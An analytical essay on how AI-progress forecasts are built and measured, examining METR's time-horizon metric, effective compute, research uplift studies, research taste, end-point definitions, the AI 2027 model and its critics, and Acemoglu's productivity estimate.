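METR's time horizon looks like an answer to Lewis, since its unit is an hour of skilled human work. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours.) It then runs each AI six times on each task, with a program to score most of the results, and fits the curve

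ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t,

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the AI's results. The 50 per cent horizon is the t at which p is one half. If a = 4.83 and b = 0.7, for example, it is about two hours. The 80 per cent horizon on the same curve is only about half an hour, so a forecaster has to say which of the two he is using.

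*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reported the seven-month doubling time, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Within a year the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and soon afterwards it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, advised against taking the figure literally, because its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier ones less. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons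 of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data to check whether the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for an AI. It predicts difficulty well across the whole dataset, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. The *AI 2027* forecasters started one of their models at 15 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range. Nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unevenly among longer tasks, which makes it even harder to tell whether each doubling is easier than the last.

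Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI a unitless ability score based on all the tasks it attempted. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's graph, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from their own improved model were. METR's figures may therefore partly be a general ability score expressed in hours.

The hours are also uncertain. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would hardly change the doubling time, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. But it would change the date at which a forecast reaches a fixed threshold. A factor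 of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every 4.5 months.

METR acknowledges that its measure covers only tasks with full instructions and an automatic check, and that the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the work as a whole. Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

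*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, many of them much longer and more open-ended, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. The longer tasks help, but forecasters still use the variable far beyond the tasks that define it. The earlier set stopped at about 30 hours. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, a month and a half of work, is about eight times as long, and Lifland's, ten years, is more than 600 times as long. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so timing someone on a ten-year task would take ten years.

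### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Effective compute also has a unit, a FLOP used with the algorithms of a reference year. If a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and its algorithms are 100 times as efficient as those of 2020, the run's effective compute is 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. The company can read the 10^26 from its records, but the factor of 100 compares the real run with a hypothetical one, in which 2020 algorithms reach the same ability with 100 times as much compute.

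Hernandez and Brown estimated that factor directly for image classifiers. For frontier models, Epoch AI uses the trend in its capabilities index and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software.

Suppose, for example, that the best score rises by 15 points a year and that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. If training compute quadruples each year, it accounts for 6 of the 15 points. An eightfold increase in compute would add the other 9, so the analyst reports that algorithms became eight times as efficient. If compute had only doubled, it would account for 3 points, and the same scores would imply a sixteenfold gain in efficiency.

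Outsiders seldom know how much computing AI companies use. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year would not affect outsiders' estimates of algorithmic growth, but if their error has been growing, they have attributed to chips some of the progress that came from algorithms.

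Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, which over three years compounds to a factor of about 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end. Much of this gap comes from definitions, such as whether to count improvements made after the main training run. Many gains also depend on scale, so one algorithm may be ten times as efficient as another on a large computer but no better on a small one. For some abilities, there may be no factor at all. If no amount of computing would have let a 2020 method do a day's programming, today's model has no equivalent in 2020 FLOP for that task.

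Still, this variable has a clearer meaning than "location". Someone who claims a threefold gain can name the benchmark and the models, which a skeptic can then retrain. But a single growth rate for "algorithms" lacks a clear referent.

### How much AI speeds up research

An uplift of 2 means that work takes half as long with AI as it would without it. Nobody can observe the same person doing the same work both ways, so the best evidence comes from random assignment. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, which is an uplift of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

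METR thought the uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in its follow-up were too low, because some programmers had become so unwilling to work without AI that they kept certain tasks out of the trial. AI probably helped most with those tasks.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later study by two METR researchers, avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and some kind of AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a clean measurement of one model against another on one task, but not of the uplift over working without AI.

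Staff surveys are easier to run but provide much weaker evidence. Anthropic's heavy users reported a median uplift of 2. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan did not believe it, given how badly METR's programmers had misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic survey in May 2026 and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

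Forecasts need the uplift for a whole laboratory, which can be much lower than the uplift for programmers. If coding takes half of the researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, their work as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

The AI Futures Project's November update relies on the estimate for Anthropic in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That estimate compares the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

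In October 2026, by contrast, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the code, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

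The two statements are compatible, though he may have changed his mind or been speaking loosely. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI the pace of research would have fallen to 0.7 of what it was. If AI keeps the pace where it was, the index rises as steadily as before, yet the uplift is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. An index can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and it connected the change with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

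"Speed-up" therefore has at least two meanings: a change in the pace of progress, and the difference AI makes to that pace. The first is measurable to the extent that the index is. The second, which takeoff models use, also requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI.

### Research taste

In the AI Futures Project's model, progress depends on how many experiments a company runs and how much it learns from each one. The project treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as a multiplier on how much the company learns from each experiment.

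To set the multiplier, a modeller can ask experts how much more a company's best researcher learns from an experiment than its median researcher, and then guess where AI will fall on this scale. Suppose the experts say four times as much, and the modeller assumes that an advanced AI will be two more steps of the same size above the best researcher. The AI then learns 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. If the experts had said twice as much, the answer would be 8. Either estimate would be hard to check against data, since nobody records what an experiment was worth, and its value may only become clear years later.

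METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI judgement lagged well behind AI coding in late 2026, but they don't give a value for the multiplier, because there is no way to convert a useless test design into a number of standard deviations or a value per experiment.

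Research taste could in principle be measured directly. A company could take a set of research questions and randomly assign either an AI or an experienced researcher to choose the experiments for each, with the same computing power either way, then compare the efficiency gains after six months. This would be slow and expensive, and the result would apply to only one company and one model, but it could show that a guess of 64 was wrong.

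### End points

A forecast of when something will happen must also describe it well enough for people to recognise it. *AI 2027* requires its superhuman coder to match the best engineer on any coding task. Under a strict reading, an AI that fails at one odd task does not qualify. A looser reading might put the arrival some months earlier, so two sensible judges could pick different dates.

The Automated Coder, which replaced it, arrives when a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI. This definition is clever because it does not require a list of tasks. But no company faces that choice, so only its managers can say what they would do, and they may disagree. A week-long outage of the AI would give some evidence of how badly the company would do without it, which is half of the comparison.

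Broader end points are harder to date. Cotra's transformative AI has to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and historians still disagree about when that revolution began. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test, and Hong's results show how far two reasonable tests can diverge. The models at the top of Epoch's index would pass a test based on benchmarks sooner than one based on doing an employee's job.

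This difficulty arose in practice in November 2026. Anthropic's safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra wrote after reading METR's assessment that this threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Insiders and outsiders are supposed to watch for this end point, but someone had to compare a redacted report with a policy document to notice that it had possibly been reached.

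A vague end point matters less if progress is fast around that point, because a stricter definition might then push the forecast date back by only a few months. A forecaster can also remove most of the vagueness by naming the tasks, the judges and the pass mark in advance.

### Sorting the variables

The table groups the variables by how their values are obtained. Two appear twice because a variable may be measurable over one range or in one setting but not in another.

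| How people get the value | Variable | Unit | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Log-perplexity | Average loss per token | Falling by 0.156 a year at OpenAI |
| Measured | Time horizon up to about 16 hours | Hours of skilled human work | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Measured | Speed-up on a set task | Ratio of working times | 1.8 for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 |
| By proxy | Effective compute | FLOP at a reference year's methods | Algorithms improving 3- to 60-fold a year |
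| By proxy | Speed-up of a whole laboratory | Ratio of rates of progress | About 2 at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| From judgement | Research taste | Value per experiment, relative to a median researcher | No measured value |
| From judgement | Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Hours of skilled human work | 1.5 months to 10 years |

The last two rows are similar to "location", in that a familiar word makes a number seem better founded than it is. Most people believe that some scientists have better taste than others, just as they believe that a good location helps a shop. But that belief is no evidence for a multiplier of 8 rather than 64, and the algebra would be the same if the modeller had called the variable "luck". None of these values came from observing the thing itself. McGrattan and Prescott used population, and the forecasters use their own estimates or those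 of experts.

The comparison fails in two respects. First, McGrattan and Prescott did not describe any observation that would show that one country has more location per head than another. Such an observation can be described for research taste, and we will eventually learn whether the thresholds for a superhuman coder were roughly right, since an AI with a two-month horizon either will or won't be able to replace a company's programmers. Second, the forecasters tell readers that these values are guesses, publish ranges for many of them, and let anyone change them on a web page.

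Romer offered to bet that nobody would measure "location". The same bet about research taste would be riskier, because METR has already started collecting data on whether AI can exercise judgement in research, though it has not yet found a way to express the results as a multiplier.

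## Whether the mathematics carries the conclusion in AI forecasts

A forecaster who has to guess the decisive numbers could guess the date directly. The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, suspected that the equations in *AI 2027* added little to the guesses. On this account, a forecaster can think hard and make up some numbers, or can also make up a model to put the numbers into. People find a forecast with a model harder to argue with, although its numbers are just as made up.

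### Fifty curves drawn by hand

Dynomight thinks simulation beats intuition when the subject of a forecast follows well-understood rules that interact in complicated ways. The climate meets both conditions. The number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2105 doesn't meet the first, because a model would have to cover most of world politics. A good forecaster might just note that nine countries acquired the weapons in the past 80 years and guess about 18. The time-horizon model in *AI 2027* has no separate variables for money, chips or algorithms. It mostly extends one line on a graph, and dynomight could not see why that needed a formal model.

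The blogger drew 50 plausible continuations of the line by hand and recorded when each one reached three thresholds, all at an 80 per cent success rate.

| Length of task | Median date given | Curves that get there by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2032.3 | 94% |
| 1 year | 2034.8 | 88% |
| 10 years | 2037.7 | 54% |

These dates are much later than the time-horizon model's median, which even after corrections was November 2029 with Lifland's ten-year threshold. The hand-drawn forecast is later mainly because dynomight thought progress might well slow once companies stop spending ever-larger sums on training. This difference supports dynomight's point, because the forecasters held different beliefs about the shape of the curve, and neither belief came from the mathematics.

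The table also contains a mistake. Dynomight reports that the earliest tenth of the curves reach one-year tasks by 2029.5 and ten-year tasks by 2029.2. A rising curve can't reach ten years before it reaches one, so the dates must leave out curves that never reach the given task length. Only 27 of the 50 curves reach ten-year tasks by 2050, and nine tenths of those, about 24, do so by 2045.0. The median for all 50 is the date when the 25th curve gets there, which is about 2045 or later, not the reported 2037.7. The other two medians change much less. Readers can find this mistake because dynomight published the numbers as well as the drawing.

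Dynomight also argued that the broader case for early AI needs no mathematics. If AI reliably completing year-long tasks would mean that human-level AI is close, then it is close unless the trend in task length slows. But planning around this argument takes at least enough arithmetic to estimate a date. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 13 doublings. Counted from April 2025, that means early 2030 if each doubling takes 4.5 months and late 2032 if it takes seven.

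### What an explicit model adds

Lifland defended the guesswork in a reply to titotal that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. He argued that some major influences have no data behind them, so a forecaster has to estimate them by judgement. He called the group's model the "least bad" one available and thought it worth publishing because readers could see where the dates came from and others could criticise the model or build on it.

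The first part of this defence is sound, because a forecaster who leaves out the effect of AI on research is still assuming that the effect will stay at zero. The second part is also sound, since titotal could not have found the coding error if the forecast had rested on intuition alone. The argument that the model is "least bad" is weaker. Mowshowitz, who mostly sided with Lifland, agreed that a model also has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, though he thought this one did.

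An explicit model can also fail a test before its forecast date. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speedup was 1.7-fold. The same result could not have counted against a hand-drawn curve of time horizons, because such a curve includes no prediction about the speed of research.

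The forecasters' next step shows the limits of a model. They kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Fewer than 40 of every 1,000 futures would pass this filter, and all of them come from the model that had just failed. The forecasters looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

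A surprising measurement can also be evidence that the method of measurement is flawed. Suppose a forecaster trusts her model and is initially 90 per cent sure that the method behind an outside estimate is accurate. The chance of a figure this high is 4 per cent if the method is accurate and, say, 40 per cent if it exaggerates. Since 0.9 × 0.04 is 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 is 0.04, she should now think it slightly more likely than not that the method exaggerates. Lifland and colleagues chose to doubt their model instead. They may be right, but they could not have used their equations to decide whether to doubt the model or the measurement.

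Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubted the measurement. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, partly by showing that they would follow if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Researchers there had claimed even larger speed-ups in informal emoji polls. He then worked out what a sevenfold speed-up implies. His figures fit a rule that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, because extra people get in each other's way. Under that rule, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI.

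OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep the newest AI. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI's alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. But it suggests that people give much larger numbers when asked for a multiple than when asked what they would sacrifice.

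Tadepalli's other objection concerns the dependence test. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They assume that the steps from an AI that is superhuman at research to one that can do all white-collar work are similar to the earlier ones. Sceptics expect a delay at this point because AI companies may struggle to collect data on other kinds of work. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so its report gives these sceptics no reason to change their minds about the later steps.

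### Whether journals should have reviewed it

The economist Tyler Cowen saw titotal's critique as vindication, having argued for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi Mowshowitz found this absurd. He wrote that the episode was peer review at work, because an expert had examined the model in public and the forecasters were correcting it.

A reader replied under his post that review comes before publication because most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it uncorrected. Others pointed out that a journal's editor picks referees who are independent of the authors and decides whether the corrections are good enough. Here the forecasters decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. titotal had meant to ignore the model, and only examined it because it kept spreading. If critics examine work only once it is famous, they check influential work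 after many people have read it, and may never check obscure work.

Referees would probably have caught the missing equations and the unexplained 10 per cent figure. They would have been less likely to catch the wrong average in the code, since even Lucas's faulty proof got past the referees of an economics journal. An 18-month review would also have delayed the model until October 2026, long after the group had replaced it.

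The two sides disagree less than they seemed to, because people can still criticise an article after a journal approves it. The forecasters could also have got much of the benefit of journal review by paying titotal and Johnson for their criticism a month before publication instead of afterwards.

### How readers used the forecasts

titotal objected most to people who base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Mowshowitz replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a published estimate with reasons is better than a private hunch. Kokotajlo himself had used his forecast in this way. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because by then the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent.

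Some readers say they never relied on the model. In a discussion of titotal's critique, one wrote that he had given the technical analysis little weight and had changed his mind because people with a good forecasting record had these intuitions. Another used the model to check that the story was consistent with existing trends. titotal's six curves suggest that this check is too easy to pass, since someone could defend a curve for almost any date.

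The first reader's attitude is more reasonable than the deference Romer saw in macroeconomics, because the forecasters have a public record and grade their own predictions. Critics have also attacked the model openly under their usual names, whereas Romer's sympathisers would agree with him only in private. But readers may wrongly treat the length of the research behind a forecast as a reason to believe it, when the research informed the authors' judgement but did not determine it.

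The evidence of deference among the forecasters themselves is better, and most of it comes from their own disclosures. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and recalls doing so at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. In August 2026, surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the uplift from AI (minus 1) was doubling about every 3.5 months. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo instead used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. In the simple uplift model, this choice moves his date from November 2027 to May 2028.

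Forecasters are sensible to take each other's views into account, but doing so makes their agreement less informative. If one forecaster expects AI in 2029 and another in 2035, and each moves halfway towards the other, both will say 2032 without having learned anything about AI. An outsider who sees them agree may still become more confident.

METR's assessment had a similar effect in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why people had needed three METR staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that some readers now expected full superintelligence that year.

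### Whether the year came first

A harsher charge is that the forecasters chose their conclusion first and tuned the model to produce it. Lifland said he had tried not to do this, but had probably done it to some extent. The group also disclosed that in August 2026 Lifland, unlike the others, saw the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his values for it.

The history of the forecasters' medians is a better test than their intentions. The table's dates for human-level AI come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and some of the early ones are rough reconstructions.

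| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast came before the model. He had settled on 2027 by December 2022, more than a year before the group began its first draft. When he moved to 2028, shortly before publication, he credited Lifland and Jurkovic's model, but added that it probably convinced him because recent events had already shaped his intuitions.

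Lifland's record is different. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he had expected, which helped move his forecast from 2035 to 2032. After titotal and others found errors in the model, and METR found that AI had slowed programmers down, he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033. Results from the group's next model moved it to 2035. In April 2026, both men moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. Someone defending a fixed conclusion would not have spent most of a year moving away from it. Both men also adjust the model's output for what they think it leaves out.

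The gap between the title and the medians has an innocent statistical explanation. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10 per cent probability to the years before 2027, 18 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 12 per cent to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, with a smaller share for each. Her most likely single year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029.

Kokotajlo and colleagues may have made the story even faster by writing it one period at a time. They say they were not aiming for a particular ending. If a story has ten steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one month and a 40 per cent chance of taking three, a writer who picks the likelier length each time gets a story lasting ten months. The average is 18 months, and the chance that all ten steps take one month is about 0.6 per cent.

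The year in the title made it easy to mistake 2027 for the central forecast. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the group's new medians, which made the delay look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The group complained about the articles but conceded that it had not reported its old medians prominently.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent

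People who distrust dramatic forecasts often prefer a modest one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. His formula multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work.

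| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks |
| Part of it that companies can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | Average of two experiments, on writing and customer service |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | Industry data |

The first two numbers multiply to 0.046, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of all work. The other two multiply to about 0.143, so the saving on that work is about 14.3 per cent. Multiplying these two results gives 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over the decade. Acemoglu then reduced this to 0.53 per cent, on the grounds that the experiments had studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

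The model does well on measurement, since every input has a clear meaning and a unit. It does less well on identification, because the 23 per cent comes from systems that inspect images, and nobody knew whether it would hold for systems that write text and code. If it were 50 per cent, the result would be 1.4 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other published estimates and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points *a year*, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would automate 25 per cent of work tasks and expected a gain of about 9 per cent over the decade.

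The form of the equation matters even more than its inputs. If AI took over every task in the economy at Acemoglu's cost saving per task, productivity would rise once, by about 14 per cent. His formula cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs, because it has no term for AI that speeds up research. In a takeoff model, the result depends on whether r is above or below 1. Acemoglu's result is not evidence against a takeoff, because his formula rules one out by assumption.

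Acemoglu said openly that he left out major scientific advances made with AI because he thought them unlikely to matter much within ten years. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that Acemoglu's own theory describes four ways AI can raise productivity, and that Acemoglu dismissed two of them, better machines for already automated tasks and entirely new tasks, without good evidence. Tabarrok is disputing an assumption that Acemoglu stated, so Acemoglu passes most of the dependence test.

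His abstract is less careful in saying that the gain will be "no more than" 0.66 per cent. The multiplication gives an estimate that depends on four inputs and a list of omissions, not an upper limit. This is a small example of the slippage Romer described, since "about" would have corrected the sentence. The article reached a modest conclusion and passed peer review before *Economic Policy* published it in 2025, but its answer still depends on a number nobody had measured for the purpose, which is the weakness critics found in *AI 2027*.
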